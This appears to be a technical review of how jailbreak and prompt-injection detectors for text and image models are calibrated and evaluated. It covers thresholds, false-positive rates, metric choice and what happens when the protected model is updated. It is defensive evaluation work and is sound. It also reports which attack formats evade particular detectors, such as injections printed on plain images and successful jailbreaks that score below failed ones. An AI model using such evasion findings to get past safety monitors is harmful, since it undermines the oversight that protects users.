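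### Sharing, resetting or recalibrating

Azov and colleagues compared three regimes on small models that accept both text and images. In the shared regime, every model used the same settings and the same thresholds, 0.70 for text and 0.90 for images. They chose these using validation data from Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5. In the threshold-only regime, they kept the shared settings but reset the two thresholds for each model. For full recalibration, they chose both the settings and the thresholds again for each model. They aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% on the validation data in all three regimes.

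The shared settings were chosen without Gemma-4, so its results test whether they suit a new model. The table gives F1 on the test data.

| Model | Input | Shared | Threshold only | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-3 | images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4 | text | 0.62 | 0.79 | not tested |
| Gemma-4 | images | 0.68 | 0.98 | not tested |
| Phi-3.5 | text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
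| Phi-3.5 | images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| SmolVLM2 | text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| SmolVLM2 | images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The next table shows how far the thresholds moved in the threshold-only regime, with the error rates that followed.

| Model | Input | Shared threshold | Reset threshold | Detection rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | text | 0.70 | 0.61 | 77.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemma-3 | images | 0.90 | 0.90 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
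| Gemma-4 | text | 0.70 | 0.59 | 66.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4 | images | 0.90 | 0.61 | 96.4% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3.5 | text | 0.70 | 0.69 | 57.9% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | images | 0.90 | 0.68 | 97.5% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLM2 | text | 0.70 | 0.97 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLM2 | images | 0.90 | 0.92 | 22.8% | 0.2% |

To keep two models within the limit, a shared threshold must be at least as high as the stricter model needs. For images, Gemma-3 needed 0.90, so the shared threshold was already right for Gemma-3 and far too high for Phi-3.5. Gemma-3's unchanged F1 on images therefore doesn't mean that its threshold was unimportant. For text, Phi-3.5 needed the higher threshold, and only Gemma-3 gained from the reset.

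The shared image threshold can't have caused false alarms on Phi-3.5, because the lower threshold caused none. With no false alarms, an F1 of 0.50 implies a detection rate of about 33%. The same calculation for Gemma-4 gives about 52%, compared with 96.4% after the reset.

SmolVLM2 needed higher thresholds than the shared ones, so the reset made its detector stricter and lowered its F1. For text, no threshold met the limit, so 0.97 is the value with the fewest false alarms on the validation data.

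Full recalibration beat threshold-only recalibration in four of the six cases where both were tried. On Gemma-3, it used only the later half of the layers for images and raised detection from 54.5% to 70.7%, still without false positives. On Phi-3.5, however, it raised the false-positive rate on images from zero to 10.7%. Full recalibration searches over 175 combinations, so it can overfit the validation data more easily than a search for one threshold.

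### Text and images on one model

With all its settings reset, the detector's threshold for Phi-3.5 was 0.65 for text and 0.06 for images. For text, the detector checked five neighbours at each of 16 layers and flagged a prompt if about 52 of those 80 neighbours were unsafe. For images, it checked 11 neighbours at each of eight layers and needed only about six unsafe neighbours out of 88. At the text threshold, it would have needed about 57 of the 88 to flag an image attack.

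The number of neighbours and the layers also differ, so the difference does not come from the type of input alone. A threshold therefore only makes sense together with the settings that produced the scores. With the shared settings, Phi-3.5's two thresholds were almost equal, at 0.69 and 0.68, while Gemma-3's were 0.61 and 0.90.

Text and images may also score differently. When Azov and colleagues plotted the hidden states, text and images occupied different regions. Image attacks formed fairly compact groups, while text attacks overlapped more with safe text.

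Other studies suggest that models process harmful images differently from harmful text. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) found that layers 9 to 20 of a model separated unsafe text from safe text but showed no clear separation when the harmful content was in an image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) examined ten models and found 48 to 130 neurons in each that mattered for refusing harmful text. Disabling them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points, but the study could not locate safety neurons for images in the same way.

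SALLIE's high detection rate for images on Phi-3.5 does not contradict this. Many of the image attacks in the test were pictures of written text, which look very different from the photographs in the safe datasets. The nearest-neighbour comparison may therefore have detected the type of image rather than its harmful content.

Detectors that give only a verdict can also perform differently on different types of input. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that label text, images, audio and video as safe or unsafe. The table shows how often four of these models flagged ordinary safe questions.

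| Model | Text | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 2% | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 1% | 21% | 37% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 17% | 93% | 31% | not tested |

Each column comes from a different dataset, so some of these differences may reflect the questions rather than the medium. Still, testing GuardReasoner-Omni-7B on text alone would have been very misleading about its false alarms.

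### From a 0.1% limit to 10% and more

Azov and colleagues used exam questions, XSTest prompts and image questions as safe validation data. Their safe test data were reading-comprehension questions, Dolly prompts, hotel reviews and three collections of image questions.

They also reran RCS-KCD with the same data and 0.1% limit. This detector, by Hua and colleagues, compares distances to safe and unsafe examples. The table gives the false-positive rates on the test data when each detector's settings could differ between models.

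| Detector | Input | Gemma-3 | Phi-3.5 | SmolVLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE | text | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| SALLIE | images | 0.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| RCS-KCD | text | 4% | 32% | 7% |
| RCS-KCD | images | 34% | 9% | 1% |

False-alarm rates of 6% or more are far too high to be sampling error when the threshold was set to allow 0.1%. The zeros don't show that the limit was met, because with no false alarms among 460 images, the true rate could still be as high as 0.8%, eight times the limit.

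The figures for RCS-KCD are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. One run on Phi-3.5 flagged 347 of the 600 safe texts, or 58%. On Gemma-3, F1 for text was 0.94 and 0.95 in two runs but 0.32 in the third.

On Phi-3.5, RCS-KCD had a higher overall F1 than SALLIE (0.91 against 0.87), even though it flagged almost a third of the safe texts. F1 understates these false alarms because most test inputs were unsafe.

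Two older detectors did even worse under the same limit. EEG-Defender, which compares hidden states with the average safe and unsafe prompt, flagged 77% of the safe texts, and PIShield, a linear classifier, flagged essentially all of them. In this rerun, the researchers trained PIShield's classifier on the same validation data they used to set its threshold, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform with a separate calibration set.

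### The sources behind the errors

Most of SALLIE's errors came from a few sources, which differed between models. The table shows the results with everything reset. The attacks on reading questions, Dolly prompts and hotel reviews are prompt injections added to these texts.

| Source | Error counted | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, injections as images | missed | 0% | 100% |
| VPI-Bench, injections as images | missed | 0% | 1% |
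| FigStep | missed | 0% | 24% |
| StrongREJECT, harmful requests | missed | 39% | 20% |
| Reading questions with injections | missed | 20% | 17% |
| Dolly with injections | missed | 44% | 13% |
| Hotel reviews with injections | missed | 32% | 45% |
| LLaVA-Bench, image questions | flagged | 37% | 0% |
| HallusionBench, image questions | flagged | 9% | 0% |
| MM-Vet | flagged | 5% | 0% |
| Reading questions | flagged | 0% | 7% |
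| Dolly | flagged | 1% | 11% |
| Hotel reviews | flagged | 0% | 0% |

On Gemma-3, SALLIE missed all 140 Astra injections, which made up most of its 189 misses on images. It caught about 90% of the other image attacks, so the overall detection rate of 70.7% is not representative of either group. The researchers made the Astra images by printing each injection on a plain canvas, a format that did not appear in the training data.

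With Gemma-3's image threshold of 0.95, about ten safe neighbours out of 187 (11 at each of 17 layers) were enough for an attack to pass. A lower threshold might have caught some of the Astra injections, but which hidden states SALLIE used also mattered. When it averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead of using only the last one, it missed 24% of the Astra injections and flagged 1.7% of the safe images. For text, however, the same change made it flag more than 80% of safe prompts on both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5.

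### Replacing the model under a fixed threshold

Updating a model can also leave its detector running on a model it wasn't trained on. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model, set the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, and used the same probes and threshold on the next version. The table shows some of their 18 comparisons. The first column of numbers gives the average factor by which the false-positive rate changed.

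| Update | Change in FPR | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B to its chat version | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B to its chat version | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version | × 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

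After an update to Mistral-7B, the false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. The rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC changed by at most 0.006 in all of them. The test prompts were the same before and after each update, so new data cannot explain the changes. The rate changed less in four later training steps of the OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 models, where it stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value.

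The large changes were more common when a base model, which only continues text, became a chat model. But Shire and Kim gave most of those models plain text and most of the others text in their usual chat format, so they could not separate the effects of the update and the format.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) helps to explain how the ranking can survive. A linear probe's score depends only on movement along one direction in the space of hidden states. In four model families, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors. The base model's probe was still roughly aligned with the new direction, and AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

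However, an update can also push all prompts along the probe's direction, which moves all the scores together. If the scores follow normal curves, as in the earlier example, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises a 1% false-positive rate to 15%. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the safe scores accounted for most of what they measured. In their first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold on stored safe prompts brought the average false-positive rate to within 2% of its target.

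Fine-tuning can damage the ranking too. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes mostly survived quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely, but often failed after fine-tuning. Duan judged the probes largely by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so setting a new threshold can't raise it.

A separate guard model avoids this problem because it reads the input, not the protected model's hidden states. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) notes that a guard model's results are the same whichever model it protects. The guard model can still need a different threshold for a different subject area.

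### When a new threshold is enough

Resetting the threshold was enough for images on Phi-3.5 and Gemma-4, where SALLIE still scored most attacks higher than nearly all safe inputs. On Gemma-3, SALLIE had to use other layers to catch more of the image attacks. On SmolVLM2, SALLIE missed 60% of the text attacks and 72% of the image attacks even after full recalibration.

An operator may not be able to use validation data to tell these cases apart. With everything reset on Phi-3.5, SALLIE missed 3% of the text attacks in the validation data and 34% in the test data. For images, it missed 15% of the attacks in the validation data and none in the test data. The threshold-only version of Phi-3.5's image detector did better on the test data, but the rule for full recalibration had selected another version because that version missed fewer validation attacks.

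Azov and colleagues tested only small models, with roughly two to four billion parameters. After choosing the shared settings, they tested only one new model. The test data came from few sources, some of them very small: LLaVA-Bench, which had the highest false-positive rate on Phi-3.5, contributed 60 images. The F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.99 are based on just three sources of image attacks. One of these, FigStep, is also among the attack types in JailBreakV-28K, which supplied the image jailbreaks for SALLIE's training.

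## How far can calibration choices move a reported detection rate?

Calibration choices can change a detection rate almost threefold, even with the same detector, language model and attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues ran the detector HiddenDetect on Vicuna, it caught 77.2% of attacks with a threshold set on Dolly prompts to allow 5% false positives. It caught 26.8% with a threshold set on real users' prompts to allow 1%. Other tests of HiddenDetect used different measures, models and attacks, so their results are hard to compare.

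### How HiddenDetect scores a prompt

HiddenDetect looks for signs that a model is about to refuse. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, compiled a list of 20 words and word fragments linked to refusals, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "dangerous". At each layer, the detector takes the hidden state of the prompt's last token and converts it into one number for every entry in the model's vocabulary, as if the model were choosing its next word at that point. It then compares these numbers, *h*, with a list *r* that has a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for everything else:

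*F* = (*h* · *r*) / (|*h*| × |*r*|)

This is the cosine similarity of the two lists, and it is high when the refusal words stand out from the rest of the vocabulary.

To choose the layers, the researchers ran a handful of safe and unsafe examples through the model. They kept the range of layers where the refusal signal separated the two groups more clearly than it did at the final layer. On LLaVA-1.6, these were layers 16 to 29. The score is the area under the curve of *F* across the range:

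score = *F*₁₆/2 + *F*₁₇ + … + *F*₂₈ + *F*₂₉/2

The detector flags a prompt if the score exceeds a "configurable threshold". Jiang and colleagues don't give a value or a rule for choosing one. They evaluated the detector by AUROC, so anyone who wants a detection rate has to choose a threshold.

### One detector in five studies

The table collects results for HiddenDetect. Averages give each attack or test set equal weight.

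| Study | Protected model | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 | average AUROC, four test sets | 0.922 |
| *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* | LLaVA-1.6 | average AUROC, six attacks | 0.823 |
| Same study | LLaVA-1.6 | average F1, 10% FPR budget | 0.652 |
| Same study | LLaVA-1.6 | average detection at 1% FPR | 26.5% |
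| Gan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | detection at FPR of at most 5%, three attacks | 33.5%, 34.0%, 55.2% |
| Same study | Janus-Pro | detection at FPR of at most 5%, three attacks | 41.5%, 61.1%, 62.4% |
| Azov and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 | F1 on text, 0.1% FPR limit | 0.65 |
| Same study | LLaVA-1.6 | F1 on images, 0.1% FPR limit | 0.11 |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Vicuna, text only | average detection, 5% and 1% budgets | 52.9%, 26.8% |
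| Same study | Llama-3, text only | average detection, 5% and 1% budgets | 8.5%, 1.2% |

In the first version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues labelled their results, including the 0.922 figure, AUROC in the table but AUPRC in the text. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. Random scoring gives an AUPRC of about the share of unsafe prompts, which would be 0.96 if all 5,040 items of MM-SafetyBench were tested against the 218 safe items of MM-Vet.

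The published version uses AUROC throughout. It also swaps two column labels, so 0.997 is now the result for MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 the result for FigStep images. The corrected labels are consistent with a second experiment in both versions, in which the same detector with a slightly simpler score reached 0.977 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.830 on FigStep.

### What the metric explains

*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, the revised LoD paper, gives the cleanest comparison of metrics because it applies three of them to HiddenDetect on the same model and data. For F1, the researchers set HiddenDetect's threshold with the same 90th-percentile rule they used for LoD. The table gives the results on LLaVA-1.6. FC-Attack, which was not in the earlier comparison of LoD's results, puts harmful instructions into flowcharts.

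| Attack | AUROC | F1 | Detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 0.989 | 0.943 | 86.5% |
| VAJM | 0.968 | 0.926 | 43.0% |
| FC-Attack | 0.910 | 0.741 | 0.0% |
| JOOD | 0.907 | 0.802 | 29.5% |
| UMK | 0.837 | 0.497 | 0.3% |
| MML | 0.327 | 0.000 | 0.0% |

HiddenDetect's performance on FC-Attack can be correctly reported as an AUROC of 0.910, an F1 of 0.741, or a detection rate of zero at a 1% false-positive rate. The threshold used for F1 was intended to flag about 10% of the safe test items. If it did, HiddenDetect caught roughly 65% of the attacks at that threshold.

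A higher AUROC does not guarantee a higher F1. HiddenDetect's average AUROC was slightly higher on CogVLM (0.829) than on LLaVA (0.823), but its average F1 was much lower on CogVLM (0.395) than on LLaVA (0.652).

Differences in the metric and the false-positive limit can also explain much of the disagreement about how well FigStep attacks are detected. Jiang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.846 for FigStep images against safe items from MM-Vet. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would correspond to a detection rate of about 42% at a 5% false-positive rate and 5% at a 0.1% rate. Gan and colleagues caught 55.2% of FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.5 with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Azov and colleagues caught none of 200 with a limit of 0.1%.

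Detectors that rank prompts about equally well could produce these seemingly contradictory results. That explanation fits only roughly, because a true detection rate of 5% would almost never produce zero detections in 200 attempts. Something else probably lowered the result in the test by Azov and colleagues. One possible cause is that the safe images used to set the threshold came from a different source than MM-Vet.

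### What models, attacks and implementations explain

The average AUROC on LLaVA-1.6 was 0.922 in one study and 0.823 in the LoD tests. Both used the same metric, but they used different attacks, which can explain the gap. Removing a single attack, MML, raises the LoD average to 0.922, though the exact match with the first study is a coincidence because the attacks differed.

The sample of attacks also matters. When LoD enlarged its test from 400 MML attacks to more than 2,300 and used all 517 safe items, HiddenDetect's AUROC for MML on LLaVA rose from 0.327 to 0.579. Sampling error alone would rarely produce such a large change, so the added prompts probably differed from the original prompts. LoD concludes that its results are stable, which is true of its own detector's averages but not of every result for the detectors it was compared with.

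The choice of protected model explains some of the lowest figures. In the text-only tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, HiddenDetect's average AUROC was 0.930 on Vicuna and 0.893 on Llama-2, but only 0.626 on Mistral and 0.591 on Llama-3. No threshold could give good results with rankings as poor as the last two. Tehabsim and colleagues used layers 16 to 29 on all four models, a range Jiang and colleagues had chosen for a version of LLaVA built on Vicuna. This may be why HiddenDetect did best on Vicuna. Tehabsim and colleagues had adapted the detector, and they warn against using their results to rank detectors.

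Other implementations also differed from the original. The LoD researchers used a single layer on Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM. A single layer has no area under its curve, so they must have calculated the score differently. Azov and colleagues used the public code with LLaVA-1.6, but they describe the score as a distance from safe reference points rather than a similarity to refusal words, so either the description is inaccurate or they tested a different score.

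These differences can even change which of two detectors performs better. In the original tests on LLaVA-1.6, HiddenDetect had a higher average AUROC than GradSafe (0.922 against 0.798). When Gan and colleagues tested both on LLaVA-1.5, GradSafe caught more attacks of all three types, including 86.2% of JailBreakV-28K compared with HiddenDetect's 33.5%.

### Choices that move the number

Each row of the next table changes one choice and keeps the detector, the model and the test attacks the same.

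| Choice | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | HiddenDetect, text and images pooled, in Azov and colleagues | precision 97%, balanced accuracy 65%, F1 0.47, detection 31% |
| FPR budget | HiddenDetect on Vicuna, threshold from ToxicChat | 52.9% detection at 5%, 26.8% at 1% |
| Safe prompts behind the threshold | HiddenDetect on Vicuna, 5% budget | 77.2% detection with Dolly, 52.9% with ToxicChat |
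| Threshold from source or test data | Attention-based detector on WildJailbreak, 1% budget, in Luo and colleagues | 3% detection with source data, 25% with test data |
| Random seed | RCS-KCD on SmolVLM2, 0.1% limit | F1 of 0.02, 0.11 and 0.42 |
| Averaging | HiddenDetect on text, in Azov and colleagues | about 48% detection pooled, 44% averaged by source, 57% averaged by attack type |

The four numbers in the first row describe the same decisions. A reader who sees only the 97% precision would not know that the detector missed more than two-thirds of the attacks.

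Changing the safe prompts used to set a threshold can raise the detection rate as well as lower it. On Mistral, the HiddenDetect threshold set on Dolly was too strict for ToxicChat, flagging only 2.6% of ToxicChat's safe prompts. Switching to a threshold set on ToxicChat raised detection from 3.7% to 9.4%.

Reporting "detection at a 1% false-positive rate" can leave unclear which data were used to set the threshold. An oracle threshold, chosen on the test data, allows a fair comparison of rankings at a strict operating point, but an operator must use a threshold set in advance. Choosing other settings on the test data, as Gan and colleagues did with their cutoffs, causes a similar problem.

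A mean over seeds can be just as uninformative. For RCS-KCD on SmolVLM2, the mean F1 over three runs is 0.18, which is not representative of any of them. An operator who trained the detector once could have gotten any of the three.

The choice of average matters most when detection rates differ between sources. On text, HiddenDetect caught 83% of the plainly harmful requests and 88% of the injections in hotel reviews, but only 2% of the injections in Dolly prompts and 1% of those in reading questions. Pooling gives the 313 harmful requests more weight than each group of 200 injections. Averaging by attack type gives the harmful requests as much weight as all three groups of injections combined.

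### The share of unsafe prompts

The mix of prompts can also change a reported F1 considerably. If *π* is the share of unsafe prompts, then

F1 = 2*π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR + *π*)

Suppose a detector always catches 90% of unsafe prompts and flags 5% of safe ones. The table gives its precision and F1 for different shares of unsafe prompts, four of which come from datasets used in this field. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags every prompt.

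| Share unsafe | Example | Precision | F1 | F1 if everything is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | BeaverTails test data of Luo and colleagues | 98% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 60% | Test data of Azov and colleagues | 96% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 50% | LoD test data | 95% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 7% | ToxicChat | 58% | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| 1% | Traffic with few attacks | 15% | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Equally good detectors can have F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.26. An F1 of 0.88 is impressive on ToxicChat but meaningless on the BeaverTails test data, where a detector could reach it by flagging every prompt.

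The share of unsafe prompts can also change which of two detectors scores better. Suppose a stricter detector than the one above catches 80% of unsafe prompts and flags 1% of safe ones. When half the prompts are unsafe, its F1 is lower, at 0.88 against 0.92. When 1% are unsafe, its F1 is higher, at 0.57 against 0.26, because most flags are now false alarms and the stricter detector raises far fewer of them. Tests with mostly unsafe prompts therefore favour lenient thresholds that suit few real services.

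Readers who know the detection rate and false-positive rate can convert a published F1 to another mix of positive and negative examples. The F1 and the original mix aren't enough on their own, because many combinations of the two rates produce the same F1.

### What counts as unsafe?

Most of the studies above count every harmful request or attack prompt as unsafe, whether or not it works, but Gan and colleagues tested only attacks that had succeeded against the protected model. This could be one reason for HiddenDetect's low detection rates in their study, because HiddenDetect relies on signs of refusal and a successful attack has, by definition, avoided a refusal. Jiang and colleagues found weaker refusal signals in jailbreak prompts than in direct harmful requests.

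Luo and colleagues measured how much the definition can matter. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of test requests, and inserted each into one of five kinds of jailbreak template. Llama-3.1-8B replied to all of them, and the guard model Llama Guard 3 classified 27 of the attacks as successful and 73 as failures. The detector was the attention-based one from the earlier audit.

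With a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, the detector flagged 5.7% of safe prompts. It removed 42.5% of the failed attacks (31 of 73) and 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). The usual definition of detection rate counts both kinds of attack and gives 35%, but an operator who wants to prevent harmful replies would care more about the 14.8%. With the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, the detector flagged 11.1% of safe prompts and its overall detection rate rose to 67%, but it still removed only eight of the 27 successful attacks.

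The filter still removed about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking with the same false-positive rate, but it mostly blocked attacks that the model would have refused anyway. Among the attacks, the AUROC for ranking successes above failures was 0.220, so a successful attack usually scored lower than a failed one. Several other internal scores, including one based on refusal words, showed the same reversal, which supports the explanation above for HiddenDetect's results.

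The detector caught four of only 27 successful attacks, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 34%. The gap in detection rate between failed and successful attacks was 27.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.8 to 44.8), so some gap is likely but its size is uncertain. The reversal also depends on the model. When Mistral answered the same prompts, the detector's scores separated successful from failed attacks no better than chance. Mistral complied with 68% of the harmful requests without a template, so the templates made little difference.

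No human checked the outcome labels. A second judge, the language model Qwen3-14B, found 14 successes, all among the 27, but the AUROC stayed at 0.220. Luo and colleagues excluded a third automated judge from their main conclusions because it classed about 30% of plain refusals as successful attacks. Agreement among the three judges was low. For Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a prompt, the success rate was 94% according to Llama Guard 3 and 26% according to Qwen3. Changing the judge can therefore alter which prompts count as unsafe more than most threshold changes would alter which prompts a detector flags.

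Counting only successful attacks makes the set of unsafe prompts depend on the protected model and how it generates replies, so two studies of the same attack can end up with different test prompts. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting both the detection of harmful intent and the outcomes on the protected model.

### What a report needs to state

Two detection rates are comparable only if readers can tell what differs between the tests. For that, a report needs to state:

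- the detector's settings and reference data, any changes from the original version, and the model it protects;
- the source and number of safe prompts used to set the threshold, the rule, and the false-positive budget;
- whether the test data influenced the threshold or any other setting;
- the realised false-positive rate on each source of safe test prompts;
- the detection rate for each attack family, with the number of prompts, as well as any average;
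- the range of results over several random seeds or sets of reference data;
- what makes a prompt unsafe and, if this depends on the reply, which model answered and who or what judged it.

Azov and colleagues report how many correct and incorrect decisions their detector made for each model and input type, so readers can calculate its error rates or its F1 for another mix of prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection at a 1% false-positive rate for practical use and keeping 5% for comparison with older work.

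Tehabsim and colleagues adapted HiddenDetect to text and ran it on Vicuna, using layers 16 to 29. They set the threshold on about 1,000 safe ToxicChat prompts with a 5% false-positive budget, and the detector flagged 3.6% of 500 other safe ToxicChat prompts. Its detection rate averaged 52.9% across twelve families of published attack prompts, counting prompts whether or not the attack worked, but was only 1.8% on the 500 prompts in the SAA family.

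## Which repairs restore a threshold on new data, and what do they cost?

Resetting the threshold on safe prompts from the new source is the most dependable way to bring the false-positive rate back to its target. This takes a few hundred to many thousand labelled prompts, depending on how strict the target is, and the detector often catches fewer unsafe prompts afterwards. Rescaling the detector's scores needs fewer labels or none, but it mainly makes the scores more accurate as probabilities. Neither repair helps if the detector gives safe and unsafe prompts similar scores. In that case, the operator has to retrain the detector or send doubtful prompts to a second check.

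### Rescaling without labels

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks, comparing each model's confidence in its verdicts with how often it was right. For the six models that classify prompts, the average calibration error ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. Several models were over 90% confident in most of their verdicts.

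Contextual calibration tries to remove a model's bias towards one answer, and it needs no labelled prompts. The operator gives the guard model an input without content, such as a single space, and records the probabilities *b* of the two answers. The probabilities *p* for each real prompt are then corrected as follows:

new odds of "unsafe" = (*p*₍unsafe₎ / *p*₍safe₎) ÷ (*b*₍unsafe₎ / *b*₍safe₎)

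A corrected score exceeds 0.5 only if the model gives the prompt a higher probability of being unsafe than it gives the space. The correction therefore has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold from 0.5 to *b*₍unsafe₎. Llama Guard 3 gives the space a 9.5% probability of being unsafe, so its threshold becomes 0.095. Its F1 in *SEA-SafeguardBench* peaked at a similar threshold, about 0.1.

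Liu and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered the average error on prompts for five of the six models. However, two of their seven prompt benchmarks contain only unsafe prompts, so lowering the threshold can't cause false alarms on them. The last column of the table excludes those two.

| Guard model | Equivalent threshold | Calibration error, seven benchmarks | Calibration error, five benchmarks with safe prompts |
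|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.245 | 28.5% → 25.8% | 19.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.011 | 22.9% → 20.0% | 20.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.095 | 16.1% → 15.4% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.706 | 22.7% → 21.7% | 19.7% → 15.2% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.469 | 22.0% → 21.8% | 15.5% → 15.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.005 | 14.4% → 24.1% | 18.1% → 33.7% |

On benchmarks that include safe prompts, only two of the six models improved, and WildGuard became much worse. A model's output on a blank input is weak evidence for where its threshold should be.

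Batch calibration uses the model's average output on a batch of unlabelled prompts in place of its output on a blank input. This works badly when nearly all the prompts are safe or nearly all are unsafe, because the correction treats the lopsided average as bias. On HarmBench's prompts, which are all unsafe, it raised WildGuard's error from 6.3% to 30.6%. Most real traffic is safe, so it is lopsided in the other direction.

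### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling requires a small labelled sample of safe and unsafe prompts. It divides the guard model's numbers for "unsafe" and "safe", *u* and *v*, by a constant *T*:

score = exp(*u*/*T*) / (exp(*u*/*T*) + exp(*v*/*T*))

A *T* above 1 moves every score closer to 0.5. If *u* exceeds *v* by 4, the original score is 0.98, a *T* of 2 gives 0.88 and a *T* of 8 gives 0.62. The operator picks the *T* that makes the sample's labels most probable. Unlike the Platt scaling that Luo and colleagues used, the formula has no term that shifts all the scores up or down, so no score crosses 0.5 and verdicts at that threshold stay the same.

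The source of the sample matters here too. Liu and colleagues chose *T* on XSTest and applied it to WildGuard's test prompts, which lowered the first Llama Guard's error from 28.6% to 26.0%. Choosing *T* on 100 prompts from WildGuard's training data instead lowered it to 19.9%. The remaining error is probably so large because Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe test prompts but flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. Its "safe" verdicts therefore needed a much larger correction than its "unsafe" ones, but a single *T* adjusts both in the same way.

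In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) obtained larger gains with six general language models acting as moderators. The test combined seven benchmarks, with about 200 items from each, half of them safe. Hu chose one temperature per model on half of the items and measured calibration error on the other half, repeating this for 20 random splits. The error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Both halves came from the same benchmarks, so the result does not show that a temperature chosen on one source works on another.

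Reducing calibration error can leave the false-positive rate unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the safe items both before and after its calibration error fell from 36.8% to 11.8%.

Like Platt scaling, temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, so every threshold on the new scale flags the same prompts as some threshold on the old one. The best detection rate available at any false-positive rate therefore stays the same. In the ten-prompt example from the beginning, the phishing request scored 0.40 and the harmless Python question 0.50. A temperature of 2 raises the phishing request's score to 0.45 and leaves the Python question's at 0.50, so any threshold low enough to flag the phishing request still flags the Python question.

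### How many local safe prompts?

An operator can reset the threshold by applying the quantile rule to safe prompts from the new source. This brought false-positive rates back to about 5% in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, and it was enough to repair SALLIE's image detector on two models.

The number of prompts required follows from the binomial distribution. With *n* safe prompts and a false-positive budget *α*, the realised rate will be within *d* of the budget about 95% of the time if

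*n* ≈ 3.84 × *α*(1 − *α*) / *d*²

| FPR budget | Prompts needed to stay within half of the budget | Prompts needed to stay within a fifth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290 (2.5% to 7.5%) | 1,800 (4% to 6%) |
| 1% | 1,500 (0.5% to 1.5%) | 9,500 (0.8% to 1.2%) |
| 0.1% | 15,000 (0.05% to 0.15%) | 96,000 (0.08% to 0.12%) |

Testing the new threshold requires more safe prompts, which add sampling error. With 200 prompts for calibration, 500 for testing and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. This is roughly why Tehabsim and colleagues treated measured rates of up to 9% as possibly due to chance.

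Synthetic conversations are a poor substitute for deployment data when setting a threshold. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a gradient-based detector on conversations with several turns. A threshold that flagged 8.74% of safe synthetic conversations flagged 90.85% of safe real ones from WildChat. AUROC also dropped from over 0.97 to about 0.76, so a new threshold would have solved only part of the problem.

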